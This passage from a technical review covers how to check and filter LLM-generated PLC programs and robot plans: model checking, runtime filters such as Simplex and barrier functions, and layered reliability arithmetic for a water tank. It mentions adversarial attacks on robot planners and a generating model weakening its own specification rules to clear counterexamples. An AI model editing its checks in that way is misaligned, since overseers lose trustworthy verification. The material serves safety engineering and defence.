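| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 49.6–79.5% |
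| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 53.8–78.6% |
| SemaPLC without its tools and instructions | 55.3% | 34.2–71.8% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 67.5–82.1% |

A program passed if the model checker confirmed at least 80% of its properties, so it could violate one in five and still pass. Properties that the checker could not decide counted as violated, which lowered the scores of some correct programs.

While SemaPLC writes a program, it reviews the requirement, compiles the code and runs it with forced inputs. In one refinery task, a set point had to be 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. SemaPLC's program compiled but produced 2,500 in both cases. SemaPLC found the mistake by forcing a low-flow signal, then corrected it. Its lead does not come from model checking. Agents4PLC, which runs a model checker inside its loop, took about 454 seconds a task, compared with 71 for SemaPLC.

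A program can pass its own tests and still be wrong. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* compares generated programs with hidden reference programs after every scan, on 301 tasks. Across eight models and four ways of generating code, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% matched the reference throughout. One program was supposed to shift four stored bits by one place. It assigned them in the wrong order, so the new bit overwrote all four, and a reset soon afterwards hid the error. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs sampled.

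The same work includes a reconstruction of SemaPLC that used GPT-4o. Its checks accepted 75 programs, but six of these (8%) did not match the reference, the same share as in the calculation for an author who is right one time in ten. The checks also rejected 42 programs that matched the reference. A different method generated five candidates for each task, repaired those that did not compile and chose between them using tests the model had written beforehand. Across the eight models, this raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%.

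Success rates fall sharply when the program has to operate machinery. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected generated programs to simulated grippers, lifts and conveyors. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. Adding a generate-and-check workflow did not consistently improve results. On the hard material-handling tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 29% of cases on its own, 31% with an adaptation of AutoPLC and 16% with an adaptation of Agents4PLC.

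All these tests used models older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so the success rates are probably out of date. The rates would matter less if each system had a sound checker with complete rules, because a low rate would then only mean more attempts. The more serious finding is how many wrong programs passed the checks these systems do have.

### Model checkers on real programs

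At GSI, a heavy-ion research centre in Germany, a personnel access system keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams. Its PLC program has too many configurations to test exhaustively. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's formal verification. GSI wrote the requirements, one team at the physics laboratory CERN wrote the program, and another CERN team verified it with PLCverif, an open-source tool. They corrected the program until it met the formal requirements. People wrote this program, but the same separation of roles would suit one written by a language model even better.

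The hardest part was handling the manufacturer's protected functions, whose code nobody outside the company can read. To include one in a proof, the team studied its documentation, recorded its behaviour in a simulator and wrote a replacement that reproduced every recorded case. The replacement for a function that checks whether equipment has responded to a command was about 100 lines long. Each replacement is only known to match the original in the simulated scenarios, so the proof for the whole program assumes that it also matches in all others.

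ESBMC-PLC is faster and more automatic, but its test programs are much smaller. On 241 benchmark programs, most written by its developers, it proved 127 safe and correctly found violations in 90. It rejected 17 that used features it does not support, and its "safe" verdicts on the other seven were unreliable because they depended on an arithmetic overflow. The median run took 0.03 seconds of processor time. Of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub projects, it could read only 115, and those it then checked had a median of six elements.

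Timers are a common obstacle to checking. With a fixed scan of 10 ms, a bounded check of a two-second deadline took 32 seconds. When the scan could last anywhere from 10 to 30 ms, the check timed out after nine scans. Adding facts about how a timer behaves cut proofs for single timers to under 0.2 seconds, but combinations of timers still needed bounded checking. In a separate set of programs generated by SemaPLC, PLCverif could not decide any of the 174 properties of programs containing a common type of timer.

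Speed comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. *ESBMC-PLC+* reports proofs 400 to 2,000 times faster than one mode of the model checker nuXmv on programs with many timers. In the later ESBMC-PLC tests, PLCverif with the related checker NuSMV took at most two seconds on each of 207 programs and always reached the same verdict as ESBMC-PLC. An engineer with a program of that size can run both tools and treat any disagreement as a useful warning.

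### Plans for robots

A robot's plan is usually a list of steps. To check it, software converts a temporal-logic rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how much of the rule the plan has satisfied so far. Suppose the rule is never to enter the office while carrying solvent, and the plan is to pick up the solvent, go to the office, go to the store room and put the solvent down. The automaton reaches a forbidden state at the second step. The software reports that step and the broken rule to the language model, which can then plan a route through the corridor instead. This is much easier than checking a PLC program, because a fixed list of steps can run in only one order.

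*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a module that translates constraints from English into linear temporal logic and checks each action that a language-model planner proposes. If an action would break a constraint, the module removes it and returns an explanation, so that the planner can choose another. In a simulated household and on a real robot, the system followed its constraints, even when they became more complex.

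*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), checks each step while the model writes the plan. It first translates the user's command into several logical formulas, groups those that are equivalent and chooses one from the largest group. It then blocks any step that would violate that formula. The safety rate, which counts plans that finish the task and obey the command, was 10.8% higher than with earlier language-model planners for drones and 20.4% higher for robot arms. The drones' plans were also 19.8% more efficient. The method's weakness is that the largest group can be wrong, since several translations can share the same misreading.

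*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system for defending against deliberate attacks. It uses a second language model, shielded from the attacker's prompts, to turn general safety rules into temporal-logic formulas for the robot's surroundings. For example, the model has to turn "Do not block emergency exits" into a rule about particular places on the robot's map. Conventional software then resolves any conflict between the plan and the formulas in favour of safety. Under attack, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans.

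That is a large reduction, but an attacker can keep trying, and the guarantee covers only the formulas, which a language model wrote.

Plan checks assume that each step will work as described. "Go to the store room" may be safe according to the map, but the robot can still hit a person who has walked into the corridor since the check. Each live command therefore still needs to be checked, even when the plan has passed.

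### Wrong rules and faulty translations

A repair loop makes a program fit its formal properties even when those properties are wrong. PLC engineers audited the benchmark of 117 tasks for Tu and colleagues and found defects in the formal properties of 43 tasks. The defects included wrong constants, contradictions and properties that no program could violate.

One ESBMC-PLC example is a stairwell light that a motion sensor switches on for 20 seconds. A plausible rule is that the light may be on only if the sensor detects somebody or a person has pressed the button. The checker immediately finds a counterexample in which somebody walks past, the sensor switches off, and the light stays on. The program is correct, but the rule doesn't allow for the delay. A language model told to repair the program would remove the delay and defeat the purpose of the light, so a person should look at a counterexample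 before the model acts on it.

The translation into the checker can also contain mistakes, and then the proof is about a different program. In *K-ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) tested an earlier version of ESBMC-PLC against an independent, executable description of ladder diagrams. The verdicts agreed for 10 of 13 programs. In the stairwell program, the translator had left out the timer, so the tool certified that the program satisfied the mistaken rule about the light. In two versions of a traffic-light program, the tool let the timers' outputs take any value, so it reported that conflicting green phases could be active together, which real timers would prevent.

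The current version rejects constructs it cannot translate exactly. It can also compare one scan of its own model with one scan of the code from a widely used PLC compiler, for all inputs. The comparison found no differences in the 104 GitHub programs it could check. It would miss an error shared by the compiler and the translator, or one that appears only over several scans.

### The device and the plant

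A program that passes a check may still behave differently on the controller. Many cheap controllers store whole numbers in 16 bits, with a maximum of 32,767, and larger results can wrap round to negative values. Suppose the tank's sensor returns a reading from 0 to 1,023 for levels up to 5 m, and the program calculates the level in centimetres as reading × 500 / 1023. At 3.75 m the reading is 767. The product should be 383,500, but in 16 bits it becomes −9,716, which gives a level of −9 cm. The repaired valve logic would then open the valve fully. A proof that treated whole numbers as unlimited would not reveal this error.

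Checking for overflow without modelling the sensors causes false positives. In *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), such a check flagged 54 of 123 programs, all wrongly, because it allowed readings that no sensor could produce. Limiting each input to the range of its hardware removed all 54 false positives. Real overflows of this kind were rare in the public programs, but one at the wrong point could suppress a high-level alarm.

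Proofs can also depend on timing assumptions. ESBMC-PLC's developers proved that a timer program would respond within 50 ms if each scan took 10 ms. A single scan of 40 ms raised the actual response time to 80 ms. The plant therefore has to monitor its scan times, since the proof holds only while they stay within the assumed range.

Other failures come from leaving out the physics. If the checker of the valve program has no model of the tank, it treats the water level as a free input, unconnected to whether the valve is open. The engineer can then check only statements about signals, such as "whenever the next minute's level would exceed 400 cm, the valve closes as fast as it can". The faulty program satisfies that statement and still overflows the tank. Kim and colleagues give a similar case, in which a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. The commands are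 in the right order, but if the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece.

A physical model adds its own assumptions. If a second pipe that the model leaves out also fills the tank, the proof is still correct for the model but doesn't apply to the tank.

### Programs that are safe and useless

The shortest program that keeps the tank below 4.0 m is `valve := 0;`. It passes every check so far, but it leaves the customers without water. A repair loop can drift towards such programs because each counterexample shows the model something the program should not have done, and the easiest fix is often to make the program do less. Even the repaired valve logic is more restrictive than necessary. If somebody requests position 4 when the level is 3.75 m and the valve is shut, the logic keeps the valve shut, although position 2 would be safe.

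Real examples are harder to recognise. The traffic-light program that the earlier ESBMC-PLC wrongly rejected never showed conflicting greens, but its sequence eventually stuck in one phase, which no safety rule prohibits. Kim and colleagues found another example in a program from their adaptation of Agents4PLC. The program had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, but it waited forever because it required the receiver to confirm receipt before the release. The model had written the same mistake into the properties, so the program passed its own checks.

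The specification therefore needs rules about what the program must do as well as what it must not do. For the tank, one rule could be "if the level is below 200 cm and the request is at least 1, the valve is open after the scan." The repaired program satisfies this rule, but `valve := 0;` does not. ESBMC-PLC can also test whether a useful state, such as a fully open valve, is reachable. It warns when a rule holds trivially, which happened for two of 207 properties.

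A person should write these rules, or at least review them against the behaviour of the equipment. The generating model shouldn't be able to edit them, because it could then remove a counterexample by weakening a rule instead of correcting the program. In the tank example, the language model needs write access to the valve logic but not to the rules, the model of the tank or the checker's settings.

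## Filtering commands while the system runs

A robot's plan can pass its checks and then become unsafe when the robot's surroundings change, and a language model that picks a valve position each minute never produces a finished program to check. Both systems need a runtime filter, a conventional component that examines each command just before it reaches the machine and passes, changes or blocks it.

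Engineers used such filters long before language models, sometimes to protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 flight in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive at a height of less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

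Auto GCAS could work without identifying why the pilot was flying badly. Similarly, a filter's proof does not depend on the language model. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the filter gets no harder to verify as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not verify the filter again when the controller changes. When a supplier updates the model, engineers therefore have to test the model again, but the filter's proof still holds. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, because a filter adds to that confidence and cannot replace it.

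The same terms mean different things in different fields. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), a "shield" in robotics usually means any filter that changes unsafe commands, while in formal methods it may mean a controller generated automatically from a temporal-logic rule. In work on language models, a "supervisor" is often just a second model that critiques the first model's output. A buyer should ask which of these a supplier is offering.

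### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to make the choice. The decision module calculates what would happen if the complex controller's command applied for one more interval and the fallback controller then took over permanently. The command goes through if the machine would stay within its limits; otherwise, the fallback controller takes over immediately.

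For the tank, the fallback controller closes the valve as fast as it can. The decision module then only has to check the inequality from the section on formal rules, and it accepts position k if level + 0.025k(k + 1) is at most 4.0 m.

Some decision modules check only the state of the machine, not the proposed command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that a common technique is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the distance the machine could move in one time step. At the tank, such a module has to allow for a minute at position 4, so it would hand over whenever the level was above 3.50 m. It would block position 1 at 3.6 m, although that position is safe up to 3.95 m.

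The guarantee holds only if the decision module and the fallback controller run correctly. If all three parts share a computer, a crash or malware could disable them all. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves the two trusted parts to a separate chip. The tank's PLC provides similar separation, as long as the machine that runs the language model cannot change the PLC's program.

The original design also requires a verified fallback controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at run time can remove this requirement. Its fallback controller proposes a complete plan that ends in a safe state, and a trusted monitor checks it. If the next plan fails the check, the machine continues with the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of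 F-16s, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

Designers also have to decide when the main controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, which can make the machine switch rapidly between controllers and wear out its actuators. A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed time or a person's approval. For the tank, an unlatched filter could handle single bad proposals, and a latch could keep the fallback controller in charge after ten bad proposals in a day.

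### Choosing the nearest safe command

A filter can also replace an unsafe command with a similar safe one. The tank has only five positions, so a shield can list the safe positions for each level in advance, then choose the one closest to the requested position.

Suppose the level is 3.60 m with the valve and the outlet both shut, and a faulty model proposes position 4 every minute.

| Minute | Valve with Simplex | Level at end | Valve with shield | Level at end |
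|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.60 m | 3 | 3.75 m |
| 2 | 0 | 3.60 m | 2 | 3.85 m |
| 3 | 0 | 3.60 m | 2 | 3.95 m |
| 4 | 0 | 3.60 m | 1 | 4.00 m |
| 5 | 0 | 3.60 m | 0 | 4.00 m |

Both filters satisfy the rule. The shield delivers more of the water the model commands, but a model that keeps issuing bad commands can fill the tank to its exact limit, where any error in the level reading causes an overflow. Simplex blocks all the water and leaves a 40 cm margin.

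A robot arm has a continuous range of commands, so no table can list them all. Control barrier functions handle this case. The engineer finds a function h that is zero or positive exactly when the state x is one the filter must keep the machine in. The filter then allows a command u only if

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h would change if the command were zero, and the second is the amount the command adds to that rate. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the inequality allows h to fall quickly far inside the safe region but prevents it from falling at the boundary. The filter picks the command closest to the request among those that satisfy the inequality, usually by minimising the squared difference.

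Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall. If the car can brake at up to 1 m/s², it needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. At distance d from the wall, a suitable function is h = 2d − v², and the inequality becomes

−2v(1 + u) + αh ≥ 0

where u is the acceleration and α is now a constant. At 10 m from the wall and 4 m/s, h is 4. With α = 1, the filter requires braking of at least 0.5 m/s². With α = 10, it permits any acceleration up to 4 m/s², so it would intervene later and more sharply. When h reaches zero, either version requires full braking.

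Distance alone would not work as h. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the inequality would put no limit on the driver's command. A rule for the tank has the same problem if it uses only the level and leaves out the time the valve takes to close.

### Planning a way out

A predictive filter searches for a short plan that starts with the proposed command, stays within all the limits and ends in a state known to be safe. If it finds one, it lets the command through; if not, it searches for the command closest to the proposed one that does have such a plan. For example, if the water is at 3.75 m and the proposed command is valve position 2, the plan could be "2, 1, 0", which ends with the valve shut and the water at 3.90 m.

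A disturbance or a lack of computing time may make the next calculation fail. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter then follows the rest of the last valid plan until the system reaches the safe end state. For the tank, that means positions 1 and 0. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) extends the method to machines that have already broken a limit, so that the filter can guide them back.

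Each type of filter requires different knowledge of the machine.

| Filter | What the engineer must supply | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A fallback controller, with either a formula for its safe states or a way to simulate it | Machines with an obvious safe manoeuvre |
| Shield | The effect of every command in every relevant state | Machines with a few distinct commands |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion and a formula for h | Fast machines that need smooth corrections |
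| Predictive filter | A model several steps ahead, a safe end state and enough computing time | Machines with several limits to satisfy at once |

All four also need an accurate reading of the current state and the real limits of the actuators. Finding h is the hardest part of using barrier functions, and for complicated machines the known methods often give a safe region much smaller than the true one. Simulating a fallback manoeuvre avoids the need to find h and works better when the surroundings change, but the forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead the filter simulates.

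The safe end state also depends on the machine. A ground vehicle can stop, but an aeroplane may have to circle and a spacecraft may have to enter a safe orbit. Shutting the valve keeps the tank from overflowing, but the valve can't stay shut permanently, because customers would run out of water. The plant's conventional level controller has to take over if the language model stays unavailable.

### Safety layers on robot models

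Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, added a safety layer called ATACOM to two existing robot models, π0 and Octo. The layer bends each command so that the arm can slide along the boundary of its permitted space but not cross it. It calculates

a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s) a_model

where s is the robot's state and a_model is the model's command. The matrix B redirects that command along the permitted directions. The drift term compensates for changes that the robot's own dynamics cause, and the error term pulls the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it over the boundary.

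The method assumes that the engineer knows the robot's state and how it responds to commands, which for most of these tasks requires only the geometry of the arm. It also assumes that the safety limits are known, smooth formulas. In the tests, one formula required spheres around the arm to stay away from boxes that the researchers themselves drew around the obstacles.

Tölle and colleagues trained π0 on 300 safe demonstrations of picking up objects. Without the safety layer, the arm still often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With the layer, every run was safe and the success rate was similar on average, though lower on the hardest task. Successful runs took an average of 25 seconds with the layer and 23 without it. On the easiest task, the layer improved both speed and success, because the arm kept a better grip when it didn't hit the table. In simulated air hockey, Octo had also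 been trained on safe examples, but it stayed within its limits only with the layer.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) reports less encouraging results on a harder problem. The filter uses barrier functions to keep a robot arm away from a moving object unrelated to its task. Cameras find the object, and five ellipsoids represent the gripper, wrist and forearm. An attempt counts as a collision if the object moves by more than 1 mm.

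| Simulated result with moving objects | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Recorded contact between robot and object | 53.85% | 13.17% |
| Finished the task | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Finished the task without a collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |

On a physical arm, the filter reduced contacts from 11 of 16 attempts to 3 of 16.

The filter's mathematical guarantee assumes a stationary object, exact measurements and continuous corrections. In practice, the filter estimates the object's shape from camera images, updates its position every fifth step and holds each command for 50 milliseconds. It also approximates how the rest of the arm moves when the gripper does. Better cameras alone would not prevent most of the collisions. In the test where the object moved 300 mm away, giving the filter the object's exact shape and movement reduced collisions only from 22.44%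 to 18.43%.

The filter also runs the model's original command when no command satisfies all its constraints, which is dangerous. Agarwal and Raghunathan acknowledge this and treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result without a guarantee. A filter for a plant should switch to a fallback controller when no command meets its constraints.

### FEARL and the limits of network verification

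These filters sit outside the robot model. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, June 2026) presents FEARL, a method that instead redesigns the controller so that the network that chooses the action is small enough to verify.

A verifier for neural networks searches a given range of inputs for one that produces a forbidden output. If it proves there is none, the network is safe throughout that range. The problem is NP-complete, which does not prove that it must take exponential time, but existing verifiers handle only fairly small networks, far smaller than a modern robot model. In one FEARL experiment, the large model has about 256 million weights, while the part that Corsi and colleagues verify has about 2,000.

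Besides size, the type of input makes verification difficult. Nobody can write "a person is ahead" as a range of pixel values, the way an engineer can write "distance ahead below 0.2 m" as a range of inputs. Du and Chan add that existing verification methods are designed for numerical outputs, so they transfer poorly to models that take text and images and answer in words.

FEARL works as follows.

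1. The large model reads the image and the instruction, then produces a summary of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1.
2. A small network with two layers of 32 units receives the summary and the readings of simple safety sensors, such as laser distances. It chooses the action.
3. Before the robot runs, a verifier divides the small network's possible inputs into a certified region and the rest.
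4. While the robot runs, actions in the certified region go straight through. Elsewhere, a shield checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The rules apply to every possible summary. For example, when the laser distances straight ahead are at most 0.2 m, the small network must not choose "forward", whether the large model's summary is accurate or hallucinated. The tank's verified PLC program likewise enforces its rules whatever the model requests.

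| Simulated task | Certified share of inputs | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% | 0.74% |

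For the vision-language-action model, replacing about one action in 90 coincided with a drop of nearly 12 percentage points in success rate. Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and finished before the robot moved.

On a real indoor robot, the shielded system had no collisions in 18 attempts, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% when the shield was off. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. With only 18 attempts, the true collision rate with the shield on could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

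The certificate is probabilistic. The target in simulation was 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region, measured by volume, breaks a rule. But a robot visits some inputs more often than others, so if the unsafe 0.5% lies near a doorway it uses constantly, that part could account for much more than 0.5% of its time. Corsi and colleagues' bound on violations allows for this by multiplying the 0.5% by the certified share of the inputs and by the highest density of visits to any input. If the robot visits some inputs 20 times as often as it would if its visits were spread evenly, the bound for the first indoor system is about 8% of its steps.

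Switching the shield off in the certified region saves computing time and shows in advance how much of the input range might need intervention. The time saved matters if the shield is slow, but the tank's check takes only a few additions, so the PLC should run it on every command.

### Late and missing commands

A filter has to run fast enough for the machine, even when the model is slower. In Tölle and colleagues' set-up, the model π0 produces commands 15 times a second, while the filter ATACOM recalculates its correction 60 times a second. Agarwal and Raghunathan's robot model takes about 177 milliseconds to produce ten actions, and the filter checks each action in about 2 milliseconds. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the same division, with a fast loop that filters movements and a slower loop that runs about once a second to interpret rules and monitor the task.

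Du and Chan point out that engineers already have methods for controllers that communicate over unreliable networks. Their paper matches each weakness of a language model with a familiar network problem.

| Language model | Network problem | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delay | The proposal relies on an old level reading |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost packet | The PLC receives no new position |
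| Output in tokens | Rounding to fixed steps | Only five valve positions are available |
| Wrong answer | Disturbance | The valve opens further than it should |

A wrong answer differs from a lost packet because it arrives on time and looks normal, so no timeout can detect it.

In Du and Chan's model, a failed call leaves the previous value in place. This is reasonable for a target that changes once an hour, but it can be dangerous for a valve. Suppose the tank is at 3.75 m with the outlet shut, the PLC accepts position 2 and the language model then stops responding. The level reaches 3.85 m after one minute and 3.95 m after two. If the valve stays at position 2, the water passes 4.0 m in the third minute. The PLC can stop it at 4.00 m by moving the valve to position 1 for that minute and then shutting it.

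The PLC can therefore tolerate one missed proposal, but it must begin closing the valve when the second is missing. It needs no separate timer for missed proposals if it checks the position it is holding each minute as if it were a new proposal. At 3.95 m, this check rejects position 2. The filter needs its own clock because it would miss this check if it ran only when a message arrived from the model.

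The filter also needs its own level reading. Suppose the model received a reading of 3.75 m and proposed position 2, but the water had risen to 3.90 m by the time the proposal arrived. Position 2 would now lead to 4.05 m. A filter that used the current reading would reject the proposal, while one that used the reading sent with it would accept it.

Failed calls tend to cluster. If 1% of calls failed independently, two in a row would fail about 53 times a year. But an outage at the provider might make 60 calls in a row fail, and the conventional controller would then have to run the tank.

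### Du and Chan's stability template

Du and Chan go further for models that adjust a conventional controller's goals. They write the value that the model chooses as

θ = θ* + δ

where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the model's error. They assume that the controller's command changes by at most a fixed multiple of δ. They also assume that the control loop is input-to-state stable, which means that the effect of its starting state fades and the remaining deviation has a limit that depends on the size of the disturbance:

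deviation at time t ≤ fading effect of the start + γ(largest disturbance so far)

Here γ is a function that increases from zero. Under these assumptions, a small error in the model's target causes only a small error in the tank's level.

Du and Chan call this result "a design template, not a theorem" because someone has to establish its assumptions for each system. The limit on δ is the hardest to establish, since no current method gives a general bound on a language model's error. They also assume only that large errors are improbable, so some can still occur. If one hourly target in 1,000 is wrong by more than 0.5 m, that happens about nine times a year.

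The PLC can supply the missing bound, though a crude one. If it accepts only targets between 2.5 and 3.5 m, and the ideal target lies in that range, the error cannot exceed 1 m, whichever model proposes the target.

Even if the loop is input-to-state stable, the model can make the level swing between 2.5 and 3.5 m by changing the target every hour. To prevent this, the PLC can also limit how far the target moves, for example to 0.1 m an hour. A stricter rule is necessary if the model also changes the controller's settings, because switching rapidly between two settings can make a loop unstable even when it is stable under each one. A minimum time between changes can prevent this instability.

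### When the filter's information is wrong

A filter's proof assumes that its information about the machine is correct. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 0.12 m low. When the water is at 3.87 m, the sensor shows 3.75 m and the filter accepts position 2. Even if the valve then closes as fast as it can, the level peaks at 4.02 m. If the model instead keeps outputting position 2, the reading reaches 3.85 m after a minute, the filter accepts position 2 again, and the true level eventually reaches 4.12 m.

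The usual remedy is a safety margin. If the sensor can read up to 0.12 m low, the filter should use a limit of 3.88 m. At a reading of 3.75 m, it would reject position 2 and accept position 1. The margin reduces usable storage by 1.44 cubic metres.

Errors in the model of the machine also need a margin. If each valve position admits 10% more water than the engineer assumed, setting the valve to position 2 when the water is at 3.85 m raises the level by 0.165 m before the valve shuts, and the water reaches 4.015 m. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers account for such errors either as a disturbance with a known maximum or as a probability distribution. The proof covers every error up to the maximum if there is one, but a distribution gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

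Missing data can be worse than inaccurate data. In the real-robot trial of FEARL, the software substituted the maximum distance, 3.0 m, whenever a laser ray had no valid reading, so a failed sensor or a reflective surface could look like open space. A safety filter should normally treat a missing reading as an obstacle. The 11 laser rays were also 18 degrees apart, so a table leg 4 cm thick could stand undetected between two of them at a distance of 0.2 m.

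A filter can also work correctly but on the wrong object. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter relies on a model to name the hazard. In 6 of 624 attempts, the model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected something else. These mistakes did not show up in the overall collision rate.

Sensors shared by several components are a particular danger. If the language model and the filter rely on the same level sensor and it reads too low, the model may propose adding water when the filter is least likely to block the command. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that simple redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the overlap in faults. In FEARL's real-robot trial, the tracking system once reported the wrong position, which disrupted the navigation, but the robot still avoided obstacles because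 the shield relied only on the laser.

Filters need checks on their inputs. Hobbs and colleagues mention regular "heartbeat" signals from each component and tests of whether a reading is plausible. At the tank, a rise of more than 0.20 m in a minute would show that something is wrong. A stuck gauge is harder to detect, because a constant reading could also mean that customers are drawing water as fast as it enters. Flow meters on the inlet and outlet would distinguish the two.

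### Filters that stop useful work

A filter, like a generated program, can satisfy its rule and still prevent a robot from completing its task. When Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter protected the gripper, wrist and forearm from collisions with a stationary object, the share of attempts that avoided a collision but failed the task rose from 1.50% to 21.94%. The model controlling the robot received no information about the filter's corrections during each batch of ten actions, so it could not plan a way round the object.

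Too many interventions can also lead people to switch the equipment off, which removes the protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of "prevent collisions" in the requirements. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to delay the automatic manoeuvre until an alert pilot would already have acted.

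The tank's owner can measure the same problem by recording how often the filter changes a command and how much water customers fail to receive as a result. If the filter often changes commands even when the prompt lists the safe positions, the conventional controller is probably the better choice.

### Combining the layers

If one in 1,000 of the model's proposals is unsafe, a model that makes one proposal a minute will make about 526 unsafe proposals a year. A filter that misses one in 1,000 of those will let through about 0.53 a year. Some would do no harm because the outlet would be open at the time, but a cautious calculation counts each one as a demand on the trip, which consists of the high-level switch and its shut-off valve.

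| Stage | Calculation | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 525,600 × 0.001 | 526 |
| Proposals that pass the filter | 526 × 0.001 | 0.53 |
| Overflows, if the trip fails twice in 1,000 demands | 0.53 × 0.002 | 0.00105 |

Demands about every two years are rare enough for the SIL 2 trip's per-demand figure to apply. The tank would overflow about once in 950 years, slightly more often than the owner's target of once in 1,000. To meet the target, the trip could fail at most 1.9 times in 1,000 demands, or fewer if other faults also cause demands. A SIL 2 rating alone doesn't guarantee this, because a trip at the weak end of that grade fails once in 100 demands, which would allow an overflow about every 190 years.

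Without the filter, the trip would face a demand about every 17 hours, or 526 times a year. With demands this frequent, overflows would happen about as often as the trip breaks. If an annual test leaves each fault hidden for six months on average, a failure probability of 0.002 per demand corresponds to about 0.004 dangerous faults a year. The tank would therefore overflow about once in 250 years, four times as often as the owner can tolerate. Multiplying 526 by 0.002 would wrongly give about one overflow a year, because the per-demand figure no longer applies at this demand rate. A valve built for rare use would also wear faster.

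The filter's claimed failure rate also needs evidence. Engineers can run the filter on the actual PLC and send it 3,000 unsafe proposals. If it blocks them all, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 similar proposals. They can also prove that its logic is correct. Most of the remaining risk then comes from sensors, timing and the valve, so the test has to include faults in all three.

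Multiplying the figures assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose the filter misses unsafe proposals only when the level sensor reads low, which happens for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours. The model uses the same reading, so during those hours it might make an unsafe proposal one time in ten. About 53 unsafe proposals would then get through instead of 0.53. A working trip might stop them all with one closure because they would come close together, but the owner's estimate of the demand rate would still be wrong.

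A fault that disables both the filter and the trip matters even more. If such a fault caused one in 20 of the filter's misses, the tank would overflow about once in 38 years, however reliable the trip was otherwise. The trip therefore needs its own sensor, logic, power supply and valve. The separate valve is easy to overlook, but the language model, the filter and the fallback controller all act through the same slow valve, and if that sticks open, only the trip's valve can stop the water.

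An operator can count as another layer of protection only if the alarm is independent and there is enough time to respond. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails one time in ten, which would reduce the overflow rate by a factor of ten. At this tank, an operator might have only two minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and close the separate valve by hand, so the owner should not claim that reduction.

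## Bounding the model's own error rate

A filter can keep the tank below 4.0 m because the level and the valve position determine whether a command is safe. But no sensor at the plant can check whether the model correctly interpreted the note "tank B job moved, carry on as Tuesday". If the model interprets it as low demand on a day when customers draw heavily, all its valve positions may pass the filter while the tank runs low. The engineer therefore needs to know how often the model makes such errors. Verifiers can prove properties of small networks for whole ranges of inputs, but they can't do this for a language model, so the available methods bound the probability of an error instead.

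### Adding up the possible outputs

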